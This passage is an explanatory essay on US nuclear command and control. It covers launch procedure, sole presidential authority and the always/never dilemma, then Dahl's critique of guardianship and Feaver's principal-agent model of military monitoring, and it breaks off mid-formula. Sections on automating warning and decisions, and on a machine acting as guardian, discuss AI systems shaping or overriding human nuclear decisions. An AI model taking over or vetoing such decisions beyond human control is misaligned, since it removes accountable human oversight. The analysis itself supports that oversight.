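# Civilian monitoring of nuclear forces and the delegation of nuclear decisions to machines

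## Who may order nuclear use and what the forces must do

Nuclear command and control (NC2) is the arrangement of people, procedures and equipment through which a country's leaders learn of an attack, decide whether to use nuclear weapons and send orders to the forces that hold them. The abbreviation NC3 is used when communications links are included. Nine countries have nuclear weapons. *Democratic Civilian Control of Nuclear Weapons* (Slocombe, 2006), by a former US under secretary of defense, reports that only the most senior political leaders may authorise use in every country where outsiders know anything about the practice. Military organisations do most of the other work. They run the satellites and radars, turn political guidance into war plans, keep the missiles ready and, if ordered, fire them.

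The decision therefore belongs to leaders, but they depend on organisations that know far more about it than they do. Some political scientists borrow terms from economics and call the civilians principals and the military their agent. Computers have long been used in nuclear warning, and advances in AI have made it a practical question how much of the officers' work, or the leader's, a machine should take over.

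The American record is the most open. *Nuclear launch process*, from The President and the Bomb, explains that officials still guard the details of launch procedure closely because they fear an adversary could use them to disrupt it. Published accounts draw on official manuals and on reconstructions by former officers and outside researchers, and they disagree on some steps.

### The president's sole authority

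In the United States, only the president may order the use of nuclear weapons, a power known as sole authority. According to the Congressional Research Service, the president can ask for advice but needs nobody's agreement, and neither Congress nor the military can overrule the order. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's highest-ranking military officer, has no command power over nuclear use. General Mark Milley, who held the post in 2021, told Congress that he was in the "chain of communication" but not the chain of command.

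The president's power to order nuclear use is clearer in practice than in law. The Congressional Research Service treats the power as inherent in the president's constitutional role as commander in chief. In *All the King's Weapons*, a study for the Federation of American Scientists, Knight-Boyle (2025) traces it largely to policy tradition. Brookings (2020) notes that the Constitution does not address the matter directly and gives war powers to both Congress and the president.

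That tradition dates from the atomic bombing of Japan. In July 1945 General Leslie Groves, who directed the atomic bomb project, drafted the directive for the bombing, and the secretary of war and the army chief of staff approved it. Knight-Boyle finds little sign of President Truman in the paperwork, and thinks his exclusion from the planning probably led him to claim authority over further use that August. The National Security Council put the rule in writing in 1948. Sole authority therefore began as a way for a civilian to control the generals. Most criticism of it today concerns a reckless or mistaken president whom no general may overrule.

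*Pressing the Button* (Lewis and Tertrais, 2019) compared all nine nuclear-armed states and found that parliamentary governments such as Britain's and India's expect ministers to decide together, even where the prime minister holds the legal power. France and Russia come closest to the American model. The study found no evidence that adversaries take nuclear threats less seriously when leaders decide collectively. This weakens the usual case for leaving the choice to one person, but only somewhat, because no state has ever had to carry out such a threat.

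Lewis and Tertrais also distinguish authority, the legal right to order a strike, from ability, the physical means to carry one out. An American president has all of the authority but almost none of the ability, so every launch requires many other people to act.

### From the sensor to the launch crew

Planning for nuclear use begins long before a crisis. Each president issues new written guidance on what the nuclear forces should achieve, or keeps a predecessor's. The secretary of defense, a civilian, adds detail, and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs turns the guidance into instructions for commanders. Military planners then choose targets and build strike options, while lawyers check them against the law of armed conflict. Much of this work happens at US Strategic Command (STRATCOM) in Nebraska, the headquarters responsible for the strategic nuclear forces. A military aide carries the resulting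 menu of strikes in a briefcase, the "football", wherever the president goes. In a crisis the president can ask for a strike that is not on the menu, but Knight-Boyle's interviewees said that planners would have time to build only a small one.

*The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair 2019) sets out, minute by minute, what would happen if Russia launched missiles at the United States. The schedule is an expert reconstruction by Blair, a former missile launch officer, and has no official standing.

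Within about a minute, US Space Force infrared satellites detect the heat of the rocket plumes. The data go at once to military warning teams at STRATCOM, the Pentagon's National Military Command Center, and the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), which the United States and Canada run jointly. By minute four, the teams at NORAD and STRATCOM must report whether they have no, medium or high confidence that the threat is real.

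The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3* describes four steps behind such reports. Surveillance collects the sensor data, and correlation combines them with intelligence. In the warning step, staff check automated displays by talking to the sensor sites. In assessment, they estimate how likely it is that an attack is in progress. For North America, that estimate rests on the sensors and on the judgement of NORAD's commander, a military officer. The Department of Defense also looks for two independent sources that work on different physical principles, such as infrared satellites and radar. But ground radars first detect the missiles at around minute ten, so a president could hear of the attack, and even choose a response, on satellite evidence alone.

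If confidence is medium or high, officers bring the president into an emergency conference between minutes four and nine. The secretary of defense, the secretary of state and the national security adviser also join, along with the chairman and regional military commanders, if officers can reach them. Blair reports that some fail to join, in exercises and in real events, and that those who do join only listen unless the president asks for their views. At about minute nine or ten, the STRATCOM commander, a general or admiral, describes the threat and the response options, estimates the deaths each option would cause, and recommends one. Knight-Boyle explains that once the president wants to discuss strikes, the call becomes a formal decision conference under the officer in charge of the Pentagon command center.

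The president chooses by about minute 17 and proves their identity with a code from a plastic card, the "biscuit". The card does not unlock any weapons. Officers in the command center then encode the order as an emergency action message, reportedly about 150 characters long, which contains the strike plan, the launch time, authentication codes and the codes that unlock the missiles. The message goes straight to the crews, who compare the authentication codes with codes from their own safes. A squadron of 50 land-based missiles has five crews of two officers each. Any two crews can launch the whole squadron, so the launch would go ahead even if the other six officers refused. A submarine launch reportedly needs four people. On Blair's schedule, the land-based missiles start leaving their silos at minute 22. Nobody can recall them after launch.

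The president is the only civilian who must act in this sequence. Other descriptions give the secretary of defense a larger role. Slocombe describes a formal chain of command that runs from the president through the secretary to the military commanders, and according to Brookings, the secretary or another official generally verifies that the order came from the president. Lewis and Tertrais, by contrast, write that a defence minister or chief of staff commonly has an important role in other countries, but not in the United States. These accounts are consistent if the secretary is part of the chain of command but the procedure does not wait for the secretary to act. Blair writes in a note that the command center may ask the secretary for permission to alert the president, but goes ahead without it if the secretary is unavailable, which suggests that this reading is correct.

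### Launch under attack and the minutes available

A missile from Russian territory needs about 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one from a submarine near the coast perhaps half that. The Congressional Research Service cites estimates that the president would have less than ten minutes to take in the warning, review the options and decide. Blair's schedule leaves about seven minutes between the briefing and the order. On that schedule, submarine missiles arriving at minute 15 would hit before the president had chosen.

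The time pressure comes from an option called launch under attack, which means firing after sensors report an attack but before the incoming warheads destroy the missiles or the command network. Missiles in silos are the most exposed part of the force because silos cannot move. Submarines at sea would probably survive, and bombers can leave their bases early in a crisis. No rule requires a president to use the option. Dumbacher's *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?* notes that the United States could absorb a nuclear strike and still retaliate, and that the Biden administration confirmed in 2022 that presidents need not rely on launch under attack. Dumbacher also describes a proposal called "decide under attack", in which the president would decide immediately but schedule the strike for later. She doubts the military would adopt it, because of its effects on deterrence and on allies' confidence.

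Critics object that a false alarm could set off a war, and there were several during the Cold War. According to the Congressional Research Service's summary, defenders reply that having both prompt and delayed options strengthens deterrence, and that a president today would be unlikely to read ambiguous signals as an all-out attack. That reply depends on the president judging calmly with only minutes to decide. Ronald Reagan asked in his memoir how anyone could apply reason in six minutes. But the defenders are right that the president may wait, and the submarines make waiting feasible. The deadline applies mainly to the silo-based missiles and the command network, and only if the president wants to launch before the warheads land.

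A president who orders a first strike has no deadline to meet. The United States has never renounced first use, and *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* (Blair 2018) called for major changes to guard against an unprovoked first strike as well as a hasty retaliation. Robert Kehler, a former STRATCOM commander, told Knight-Boyle that officers who received an unexpected order to strike first would ask what was happening and call in senior advisers. Officers must obey lawful orders and refuse unlawful ones, but only those at the command center and STRATCOM would know enough to tell the difference. A crew in an underground bunker would see that the code was valid but would not know why the order was given. The Congressional Research Service expects legal doubts to lead to consultation and a changed order more often than to refusal.

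Senior officials twice tried to add a check on the president's power to order a launch. In 1974 Defense Secretary James Schlesinger told officers to come to him or to Henry Kissinger if President Nixon ordered a launch, and Milley asked officers to call him if an order came in the last days of Donald Trump's first term. Knight-Boyle observes that nothing obliged the officers to comply with Schlesinger or Milley.

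### The five functions of nuclear command

Official documents divide this work into five functions. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *CJCSI 5119.01C* listed them in 2007, and *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025), by Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general, briefly defines each.

| Function | What it covers | Who mainly does it in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Force management | Assigning, training, deploying, maintaining and supplying the forces and weapons | The armed services and military commanders |
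| Planning | Writing and revising plans for the use of nuclear weapons | Civilians set the guidance; military planners write the plans |
| Situation monitoring | Gathering, assessing and passing on information about forces, possible targets and world events, including warning of attack | Military warning centres, with the intelligence agencies |
| Decision-making | Assessment, review and consultation about using nuclear weapons | The president, with civilian and military advisers |
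| Force direction | Carrying out decisions to launch or stop a strike, or to disable or destroy weapons | Military command centres and crews |

Decision-making in this list includes the assessment and consultation that lead up to the president's choice, as well as the choice itself. A promise that a human will decide therefore leaves open who or what does the assessment and consultation.

### Always, never and civilian control

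*JP 3-72* (2020), the Joint Chiefs of Staff's doctrine for nuclear operations, defines force direction to include both the guards, locks and disabling mechanisms that prevent unauthorised use and the training and communications that make sure crews receive the president's order and carry it out. These two duties conflict because a measure that serves one can weaken the other. Peter Feaver, a political scientist at Duke University, made this tension famous as the always/never dilemma, in which the weapons must always work when the proper authority orders their use and must never be used otherwise.

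A permissive action link (PAL) is a lock that keeps a weapon unusable until higher authority supplies a code. It helps prevent unauthorized use, because a thief or rogue crew who has the weapon still cannot set it off. But it can also block an authorized launch if an enemy destroys the headquarters before the code goes out. Slocombe lists the failure of release codes to arrive as one of the ways a proper order could go unexecuted.

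Predelegation has the reverse effect. It gives commanders advance permission to use nuclear weapons under stated conditions, which allows retaliation even if the president is dead or out of contact. Feaver and Geers, in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*, explain why it weakens "never". The permission is meant for use when commanders have lost all contact with political leaders, so they must already hold everything needed to issue a valid launch order. They could therefore also make an unauthorised order look genuine to everyone further down the chain of command.

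Feaver and Geers add a third requirement, civilian control far stricter than that over conventional weapons, which turns the dilemma into a trilemma. This requirement differs from "never" because a general who fires within the terms of a predelegated instruction acts with authority, even though no civilian has weighed the circumstances of that day. Strict civilian control can also make "always" harder to guarantee. If only one elected person may give the order, an enemy who kills or isolates that person may delay the reply, perhaps for too long, since legal succession is slow and few of the successors would know the war plans. Feaver and Geers describe the American system as a continuing series of compromises among the three requirements.

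### What a machine can be given to do

Automation enters this system in several forms. In fixed-rule automation, engineers specify in advance how the machine will respond to each kind of input. People can inspect the rules, though they may still fit the world badly. In machine learning, developers fit a model to many examples, and its response to an unfamiliar case depends on patterns that nobody wrote down. Dumbacher sees a difficulty here for early warning, where good training data are hard to produce. Language models are machine-learning systems that learn from text and generate it, so they can summarise intelligence or draft options. In September 2025 Shanahan judged them too brittle and opaque for intelligence analysis in support of nuclear decisions. He was even more worried about AI agents, which act across networks with little or no human direction. According to Dumbacher, most of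 the current American modernisation replaces analogue equipment with digital and does not necessarily add machine learning. She expects the exceptions to be in planning, the merging of intelligence data and early warning.

How much the machine is allowed to do is a separate question. It may inform, by supplying a picture of events, as the satellites do; recommend a response, as the STRATCOM commander does now; decide whether and how to strike; or execute a decision that someone else has made. A machine's sophistication does not determine how much is delegated to it. A simple circuit that fired missiles whenever a sensor tripped would decide and execute without any AI. The most advanced language model would only inform if all it did was summarise cables for an analyst. Lewis and Tertrais found automated steps in chains of command but no country in which a launch order is executed automatically.

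The distinction between informing a decision and making it is the hardest to maintain. The confidence report at minute four largely determines whether the president hears of the threat at all. Software that produced this report would formally only inform, but a mistaken finding of no confidence could end the process before any leader knew of the threat, and a mistaken finding of high confidence would begin the few minutes the president has to decide. Many governments promise to keep a human in the loop, meaning that a person must act before a system's output takes effect. Shanahan considers a ban on automated launch relatively easy to write. He is more concerned about AI in intelligence and conventional military systems, which could shape what leaders believe without their knowing it. He wants analysts to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options.

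## The theory of nuclear guardianship and its critics

Guardianship is rule by a small group thought specially qualified to decide for everyone. Its classic defence is Plato's *Republic*, where philosophers govern because they know what is good for the city. Robert Dahl, a Yale political scientist and theorist of democracy, thought it was a mistake to leave nuclear policy to specialists, but he observed in *Las armas nucleares* (Dahl 1985) that nuclear weapons probably make the best modern case for guardianship. Few policies are as complicated and none could kill as many people, so it seems reasonable to let scientists, officers and other specialists decide. The lecture condenses his book of the same year, *Controlling Nuclear Weapons: Democracy versus Guardianship*.

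The problem had worried him for decades. In a 1953 essay he wrote that atomic energy seemed to present choices that "defy wide popular understanding and control" (quoted in Arms Control Wonk, *The Well-Read Wonk on Democracy & the Bomb*, 2016). By 1985 he had concluded that a very small group had made the crucial choices about nuclear strategy and that "the democratic process was inoperable" (quoted in Born, *National Governance of Nuclear Weapons*, 2007).

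### What a guardian would have to know

Dahl expects a guardian to have moral understanding, instrumental knowledge and virtue. Instrumental knowledge means knowing how the world works and what a policy would do. Virtue is the ability and will to pursue the public good ahead of one's own.

He tests the claim to moral understanding with five questions prompted by a 1983 letter from the American Catholic bishops. They ask whether nuclear war can be justified at all, whether a country may threaten it in order to prevent it, when, if ever, a country should use the weapons, which targets are permissible, and when it would be better to surrender. Even the choice of targets is partly a moral question. In a 1962 West German war game, the players aimed only at military targets, yet the simulated death toll was between 10 and 15 million.

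Dahl also imagines a choice between two strategies. The first has a good chance of avoiding nuclear war indefinitely, but if war comes, it kills almost everyone in the United States. The second is much less likely to prevent war, but the war would kill about a quarter of the population. If, for illustration, the chance of war is 20 per cent under the first strategy and 80 per cent under the second, the expected loss is about a fifth of the population either way (0.2 × 1 and 0.8 × 0.25). Experts can help to estimate the odds, though only roughly. The choice between the strategies depends on one's attitude to risk, and Dahl denies that there is an expert answer to it.

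He adds evidence from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One would certainly save 200. The other had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. Most people preferred the certain rescue, but when the researchers reworded the same options, most preferred the gamble. This reversal was as common among sophisticated respondents as among naive ones.

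Dahl also doubts the specialists' judgment within their own area of expertise. Each knows one field well, but they all rely on untested assumptions about how the world usually behaves. American planners put several independently aimed warheads on each missile, although critics warned that the Soviet Union would do the same. The Soviet Union did, and the Pentagon later suggested that both sides go back to single warheads. As late as 1982, NORAD's warning centre had no reliable emergency power supply. The official in charge of the president's nuclear briefcase from the Johnson to the Carter years wrote that no president in that time received an update on its contents or could open it himself.

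These cases show that experts make serious mistakes, though not that voters would have thought to check the generators. But Dahl's conclusion doesn't require voters to know more than engineers, because he wants specialists to advise under someone else's authority.

Shaveko, in *The democracy and substantive justice*, rejects Dahl's defence of democracy, arguing that governing takes virtues and abilities that some people inevitably have more of than others. Even if that is true, a country would still need a way to find those people and to remove them if they turned out badly. Dahl observes that nobody has developed a satisfactory way to do this.

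### Delegated or surrendered authority

Officials may abuse the authority that citizens delegate to them, but citizens can take it back. Under guardianship, Dahl argues, citizens have given up their authority for good and can recover it only by revolution. He considers the authority of American nuclear officials delegated, because they face political controls that are formal and, to some extent, real. A defender of the president's sole authority could therefore accept all of Dahl's arguments against Plato and still reply that voters have merely delegated the decision.

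That reply is more convincing for decisions about the arsenal than for decisions to use it. Congress controls the money, and Born reports that it refused three years in a row to fund a new earth-penetrating warhead. It has no comparable control over a launch order. Van Buuren, in *The Arsenal and the Ballot Box* (2025), proposes a usable test: delegation is democratic only if the public can hold the delegate accountable. France appears to have arranged for launch authority to pass in wartime to an unelected official whose name is secret, and citizens cannot hold an unknown person accountable. Countries that rely on an ally's nuclear weapons have given up even more control. The Dutch could not stop the secret replacement of American weapons on their soil in the 1980s, despite the largest protests in their history.

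Dahl's own case for democracy also has a weak point here. He argues that a people can learn from its mistakes, as individuals do. This is plausible for decisions about which weapons to buy or how many to keep on alert, but few people would survive an all-out nuclear war to learn from it.

### Who guards the guardians

Any country with nuclear weapons must have guardians of some kind to hold them. In *Guarding the Guardians* (1992), Feaver follows American custody of the weapons from 1945 and examines the practical problem of whether civilians should oversee the arsenal instead of military experts, and how they can make their control effective. In his account, the military are the guardians and elected civilians guard them.

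According to *Mightier Than the Sword*, a book on civilian control of armed forces, the American founders worried mainly about who would control the civilians. They feared a ruler with a personally loyal army more than they feared the army itself. The nuclear record gives some support to both fears. In *NC3 Decision Making*, Wellerstein (2019), a historian of nuclear weapons, borrows the political scientist Paul Bracken's image of the civilian leader as a safety catch on a military trigger. He thinks this was probably accurate until at least the 1960s, when presidents several times resisted more warlike military advice. Recent American debate has reversed the roles, with people hoping that generals would restrain a rash president.

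A president can also exercise too little control over nuclear forces. *Nuclear Command and Civilian Control*, published by CSIS, a Washington research institute, treats presidential authority as the American solution to civilian control but calls that control precarious because presidents may make concessions to military expertise. Formal authority gives presidents little control if they cannot judge the military's advice.

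### Which democratic losses are unavoidable

Defenders of leaving nuclear decisions to a small group usually appeal to speed and secrecy as well as expertise. Van Buuren, a researcher at Sciences Po in Paris, tests the arguments from speed and secrecy against a modest definition of democracy, which requires that citizens be able to control policy by electing representatives, applying pressure through parties and associations, or taking part directly. She grants, for the sake of argument, that deterrence works. She then distinguishes the control citizens lose because of the weapons themselves from the control they lose because of strategies states have chosen.

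A state needs a single, fast decider only if it is answering a nuclear attack and retaliation would serve a purpose. A first strike allows far more time. According to an American estimate from 1985, leaders would have two or three days to decide on a first strike if Soviet forces attacked Europe. Retaliation might serve no purpose for a small country with nothing left to protect. A 1954 estimate was that ten 10-megaton warheads could effectively destroy the United Kingdom. The threat of retaliation may still deter an attack, although some theorists believe that the mere possibility of a reply would frighten an enemy enough.

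Retaliation must also be quick. Submarines could fire days or weeks later, so much of the urgency comes from the danger that the first warheads will kill everyone entitled to give the order. Supporters of democracy want an elected civilian to authorise retaliation, so the decision has to come before the warheads land. Paradoxically, this leaves so little time that only one person can make it. India has chosen to retaliate after a delay instead. Van Buuren accepts that delayed retaliation is less certain, and that governments facing annihilation have a strong incentive to choose certainty.

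Secrecy makes it harder for voters to control nuclear policy. A leader who wants to deter an attack must appear willing to use nuclear weapons, whatever he or she privately intends. Candidates who would never fire must therefore talk like those who would, and voters cannot tell which kind they are electing. If the public decided to threaten but never to strike, announcing the decision would weaken the threat. Some secrets protect dangerous technical details, but officials have also hidden accidents and understated costs. American nuclear documents take an average of 57 years to reach the public, which is too late for voters to act on them.

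Governments could recover some of this control by accepting slower retaliation, or by relying on the mere existence of their arsenals to deter, which would let them debate their intentions openly. Ploughshares, an American organisation that campaigns against nuclear weapons, has proposed the smaller step of including legislators and outside experts in the government's reviews of nuclear policy.

The other losses on van Buuren's list would remain under any strategy. A few people can fire the weapons within minutes, so citizens have no chance to refuse to fight or to withdraw their consent between salvos. A large nuclear war would probably destroy the courts and elections that survivors might use to hold anyone responsible. It would also harm billions of people who have no vote in the country that fires. Van Buuren concludes that nuclear weapons are incompatible with democracy, however much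 states reform.

Her argument is most convincing for war between nuclear powers. A single strike on a country without nuclear weapons could leave the attacker's institutions intact, and she acknowledges that accountability may not be destroyed in every case. The point about foreigners without a vote is harder to limit to nuclear weapons, since it would also count against national decisions on carbon emissions.

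### Scarry's constitutional objection

Elaine Scarry, a Harvard professor who wrote *Thermonuclear Monarchy*, reaches a similar conclusion from the American Constitution. As Harvard Magazine's *Nuclear weapons are incompatible with the U.S. constitution and democracy* reports, she finds two checks on war in it. Congress must declare war, and the population must be willing to fight it. She takes the second check as seriously as the first, and attributes much of the South's defeat in the Civil War to the desertion of 250,000 soldiers. Nuclear weapons need no mass army and leave no time for a vote. Scarry calls them "out-of-ratio" weapons because they let very few people kill very many.

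Scarry adds that citizens do not even learn when their leaders come close to using nuclear weapons. She says the public knew at the time about only one of nine occasions when presidents from Eisenhower to Nixon considered using them or came close to it. She wants all countries to eliminate the weapons. She also wants presidents to report each year how often they have considered a nuclear option.

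Scarry blames the bomb for the general decline of Congress, but it is at least as likely that Congress was willing to give up the responsibility anyway. Congress has not declared war since the Second World War, yet presidents fought long conventional wars in Korea and Vietnam without a declaration, even though there was time to ask for one. The legal argument is also stronger against starting a nuclear war than against using nuclear weapons in a war already under way, because a power to declare war does not obviously include a power to choose the weapons. Defenders of sole authority have no more support in the law, and Wellerstein calls their appeals to the Constitution and to statute red herrings.

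### One decider or several

Wellerstein examines four arguments for giving the decision to one person. The first is the need for speed, which he takes seriously, especially for close neighbours such as India and Pakistan. He also gives some weight to the worry that an enemy might try to paralyse a joint system by killing one of the people whose consent it requires, but he suggests that authority could revert to one person in defined emergencies. The third argument, that only a single mind can be decisive, resembles Plato's claim that a ship must have one captain, which Plato used to justify dictatorship. The last is that one civilian must keep the weapons from the generals, but two civilians could do that as well.

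Americans have proposed several ways to add a second consent. Wellerstein sees difficulties in all of them.

| Proposal | Who would have to agree | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Congressional measures of 1972 and 2017 | Congress, before any first use | Congress would almost never agree, so the rule amounts to a ban on first use |
| Committee proposed in 1975 | A majority of about a dozen congressional leaders | Unwieldy, and the request itself could set off a crisis |
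| Line-of-succession rule | The next two officials in line for the presidency, if anyone can reach them | Small groups are prone to groupthink |
| Legal certification | The attorney general, who would confirm that the order is lawful | The law of armed conflict is open to interpretation |
| Cabinet veto | The secretary of defense | The secretary is unelected |

Other countries may already require more than one person to authorise a nuclear strike. Wellerstein reports that Israel seems to require the prime minister and a second minister, and that Russia is believed to require two of the three people who carry authorisation equipment: the president, the defence minister and the chief of the general staff. In France, a senior officer reportedly holds half of the codes. China is believed to require the heads of two committees, but the same person currently heads both. Lewis and Tertrais, however,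 put France and Russia closest to the American model, so outside experts disagree about how much the second person can prevent.

Wellerstein considers it dangerous to rely on any single person, and notes that a two-person rule is standard everywhere else in nuclear operations. The case for larger groups is less settled. He warns that each member may feel less responsible, and cites research suggesting that members of Congress are often more warlike than the president. Michael Krepon, writing in Arms Control Wonk, doubts that legislators could help in a severe crisis and would rather reinforce the leader's judgement beforehand, through arms control and good communication with rivals. These arguments best support giving a second civilian a clear right to refuse, at least for first use. Wellerstein asks why anyone who trusts the military to stop a bad order would object to making the veto formal.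 One answer is that a formal military veto would let generals overrule an elected leader, which civilian control is meant to prevent.

### A machine as guardian

None of these writers considers a machine as guardian, so applying their arguments to one is an inference. A machine could meet some of Dahl's objections to technical experts. He challenged anyone who claimed a complete science of government to state policies in a dozen fields and let specialists judge the answers. A system with broad knowledge might do better on that test than any single expert, and it could work within the few minutes a missile attack allows. Its competence in nuclear war would still be hard to establish, because no war between nuclear powers has supplied evidence for training or testing it. It could also inherit its designers' untested assumptions about how the world behaves.

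Dahl's choice between two strategies would remain a moral one. Somebody would have to decide how the machine should weigh a small risk of losing everyone against a larger risk of losing a quarter of the population. Leaders who fixed the weights in advance would be making that choice without knowing the circumstances, and if the weights came out of training, perhaps nobody would have chosen them. A defender could reply that a machine might apply considered human judgements more steadily than a frightened president would. That is possible, but thoughtful people disagree about all five of Dahl's questions, and citizens would still need a say in whose answers the machine applied.

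A machine would have no career or fortune to protect, so it might be less prone to the ordinary corruption of rulers. But it could not lose an election or stand trial, so the people who built, approved or relied on it would have to be held accountable instead. By Dahl's distinction, leaders have delegated a task if they can inspect, overrule and withdraw the system, but they have surrendered the decision to fire if the system can do so before anyone can intervene. Nobody can recall a president's launch order either, but voters at least chose the president. Software that could only veto a launch could not start a war, but it could still prevent an elected leader from answering a real attack, even though no voter had chosen it.

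## Civilian leaders as principals and the military as their agent

Dahl counts authority as delegated only if citizens can take it back. *A Primer on US Civil–Military Relations for National Security* describes delegation in the United States as two nested stages. The public hands authority to a government, which hands the use of force to the military. Voters can judge a president at the next election. A president has more trouble judging officers, who are better informed than the president, and principal-agent theory deals with this kind of difficulty.

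### Hidden information and hidden action

Economists developed principal-agent theory in the 1960s to explain contracts in which a principal relies on an agent for work that the principal lacks the time or knowledge to do. *More Isn't Always Better* (Harnly, 2024), a study of the US Air Force, uses everyday examples to illustrate the two main problems in these relationships. An employer who hires from a résumé cannot verify everything in it. This hidden information creates a risk of choosing the wrong agent, which economists call adverse selection. A homeowner who knows nothing about wiring cannot tell whether the electrician followed the safety code or recommended a needless repair. This hidden action leads to moral hazard, in which the agent cuts corners because someone else will bear the consequences.

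Both problems arise between governments and armed forces. The army, navy and air force have reason to overstate their abilities when they compete for a mission or a budget. In wartime, civilians cannot see most of what happens on the battlefield, and secrecy rules hide more of it. Nobody can practise a real war in peacetime, so civilians judge readiness by exercises and weapons purchases. Harnly warns that judging forces by exercises encourages them to meet only the minimum standard of the exercise.

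Officers also advise the government on what it should ask them to do. *Agency Theory*, an article on civil-military relations in Africa, compares officers to car mechanics, who both diagnose the fault and profit from the repair. An officer who dislikes a proposed operation can exaggerate its cost, and one who wants a larger budget can exaggerate the threat.

Some of the information civilian leaders lack about nuclear weapons is unknown to everyone, including the military. Officers who have never carried out a large nuclear strike may give honest advice and still be guessing.

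### Feaver's model of monitoring and punishment

In *The Civil-military Problematique* (1996), Feaver describes the basic problem as how to have a military strong enough to do whatever civilians ask and obedient enough to do only what they authorise. In *Armed Servants* (2003), he treats the military's obedience as a calculation about whether civilians will catch and punish misbehaviour.

Feaver's model has three moves. Civilians first choose how closely to monitor the military. Intrusive monitoring takes resources, and they do less of it when it requires more. Officers then choose between working, which means doing what civilians want, and shirking. They weigh what they would gain by shirking against the chance of detection and punishment. If civilians discover shirking, they decide whether to punish it. Unlike most principal-agent models, Feaver's does not assume that they will, partly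 because armies are harder to discipline than employees, and attempts to do so have sometimes set off coups.

Shirking here means pursuing one's own preferences instead of those of civilian leaders. A general who works late every night for a policy the president has rejected is shirking, and so is an officer who deliberately delays or leaks to the press. Feaver assumes that officers want three things: honour, particular policies, and freedom from interference. The interest in policy is unusual for an agent. An electrician rarely minds where the customer wants the lamp, but officers may die carrying out a civilian's plan, so they prefer plans that give them overwhelming superiority.

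Civilians want to be protected from foreign enemies and to stay in charge of the military. For Feaver, staying in charge means that civilians make the key decisions in fact as well as in name, that they decide which matters to leave to officers, and that officers do nothing to weaken civilian supremacy in the long run. A military that ignored its orders would have shirked even if it made the country safer, because civilians in a democracy, as Feaver puts it, "have the right to be wrong".

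*Agency Theory* lists six forms of monitoring from the book, here in rough order from the least to the most intrusive.

| Form of monitoring | What civilians do |
|---|---|
| Limited delegation | Keep some matters, such as strategy or the rules of engagement, in their own hands |
| Incentives | Offer officers more autonomy in return for compliance |
| Screening and selection | Choose recruits and senior officers who seem likely to comply |
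| Fire alarms | Rely on journalists, think tanks and rival services to report trouble |
| Police patrols | Carry out regular audits and inspections, hold hearings and demand reports |
| Revoked authority | Take a task back, wholly or partly, or give it to another agency |

The possible punishments include budget cuts, forced retirement (sometimes at a lower rank), trial under military law, and informal measures that range from a private rebuke to Stalin's purges of the 1930s. Because officers value their autonomy, civilians can also punish them by monitoring them more closely and reward good conduct by monitoring them less.

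The civilians' choice and the officers' choice together give four possible outcomes. The upper row shows where Feaver placed two periods of American history, as Owens (2003) reports in *Civilian Rumsfeld*. The lower row follows from the same reasoning.

| | Military works | Military shirks |
|---|---|---|
| **Intrusive monitoring** | Monitoring is cheap. Officers disagree with civilians but expect punishment if they shirk (the Cold War) | Monitoring is cheap. Officers disagree strongly with civilians and doubt that anyone will punish them (the 1990s) |
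| **Non-intrusive monitoring** | Monitoring is expensive. Officers largely agree with civilians, or still fear punishment | Monitoring is expensive. Officers disagree with civilians and expect to get away with shirking |

In Feaver's account, President Truman's dismissal of General Douglas MacArthur did much to keep the military working during the Cold War. Truman was unpopular and MacArthur was a national hero, so officers concluded that shirking could end any career. By the 1990s civilians and officers disagreed more. A 1986 law had strengthened the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, and the popular and politically skilled Colin Powell held the post. President Clinton's awkward relationship with the military made punishment seem unlikely. Bessner and Lorber (2012) use MacArthur and Powell as the two cases in *Toward a Theory of Civil–Military Punishment*, which examines when civilians punish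 officers. They consider Powell's part in defeating Clinton's plan to let gay people serve openly clear insubordination, yet Powell served out his term.

The history fits the model, but it is a weak test because several causes changed together between the two periods, making it hard to tell which one mattered. The level of monitoring is also open to dispute. Feaver holds that civilians monitored intrusively in the 1990s, but Owens, who reports this view, remarks that there was practically no civilian oversight under Clinton. If Owens is right, the decade belongs in the lower row.

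Feaver also simplifies by treating civilians as a single principal, although the president and Congress both oversee the armed forces. Scholars have generally expected a divided government to give officers more freedom, because they can play one side against the other. Harnly found that this does not reliably happen. The Air Force wanted to retire the A-10 attack aircraft and had the Obama administration's support, but Congress blocked it. The Air Force also opposed a separate Space Force, as Congress did for two years, but President Trump got one anyway. The division matters for the nuclear arsenal, which Congress pays for, but the president is the only principal for a launch order.

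### Huntington's reliance on professionalism

Feaver argued against the theory that had dominated the subject since Samuel Huntington published *The Soldier and the State* in 1957. Huntington proposed a bargain that he called objective control. Civilians leave officers alone within their area of expertise, and a professional officer corps stays out of politics and obeys any legitimate government. He thought this would keep the military effective and obedient. He expected the opposite approach, subjective control, in which civilians intrude into military affairs, to lead to failure on the battlefield.

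*Agency Theory* points to a circularity in Huntington's theory. Huntington explains obedience by professionalism, but he defines a professional officer corps partly by its readiness to obey. He can avoid this by saying that officers obey in exchange for autonomy, but then obedience depends on an incentive, and his theory begins to resemble Feaver's.

Huntington believed that the United States could survive a long Cold War only if its society became more conservative and more sympathetic to military values. Feaver replies that American society became more individualistic and civilians continually intruded into military affairs, yet the country still prevailed. Owens, citing Eliot Cohen, adds that Lincoln and Franklin Roosevelt constantly interfered with their generals and won their wars.

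Feaver keeps a role for professionalism in his model, where an officer's sense of honour and fear of punishment both make shirking less appealing. His larger disagreement with Huntington is about who decides where military expertise ends. Feaver (2015) argues in *The Irony of American Civil-Military Relations* that new weapons and doctrines have blurred the old boundary, and that civilians may draw it in different places for different issues. Nuclear targeting is a good example, because the same war plan settles both the technical question of which warhead can destroy a bunker and the moral question of whether to aim at one beneath a city.

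### An illustrative inspection game

A little arithmetic shows how monitoring and punishment work together. The following game is an illustration and not Feaver's own model. Suppose an officer gains *b* by departing from instructions. Civilians look with probability *m*. If they look, they detect a departure with probability *d*, and they then impose a penalty *p*. The officer's expected penalty is the product of the last three quantities, so an officer who cares only about gains and losses complies when

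*m* × *d* × *p* > *b*

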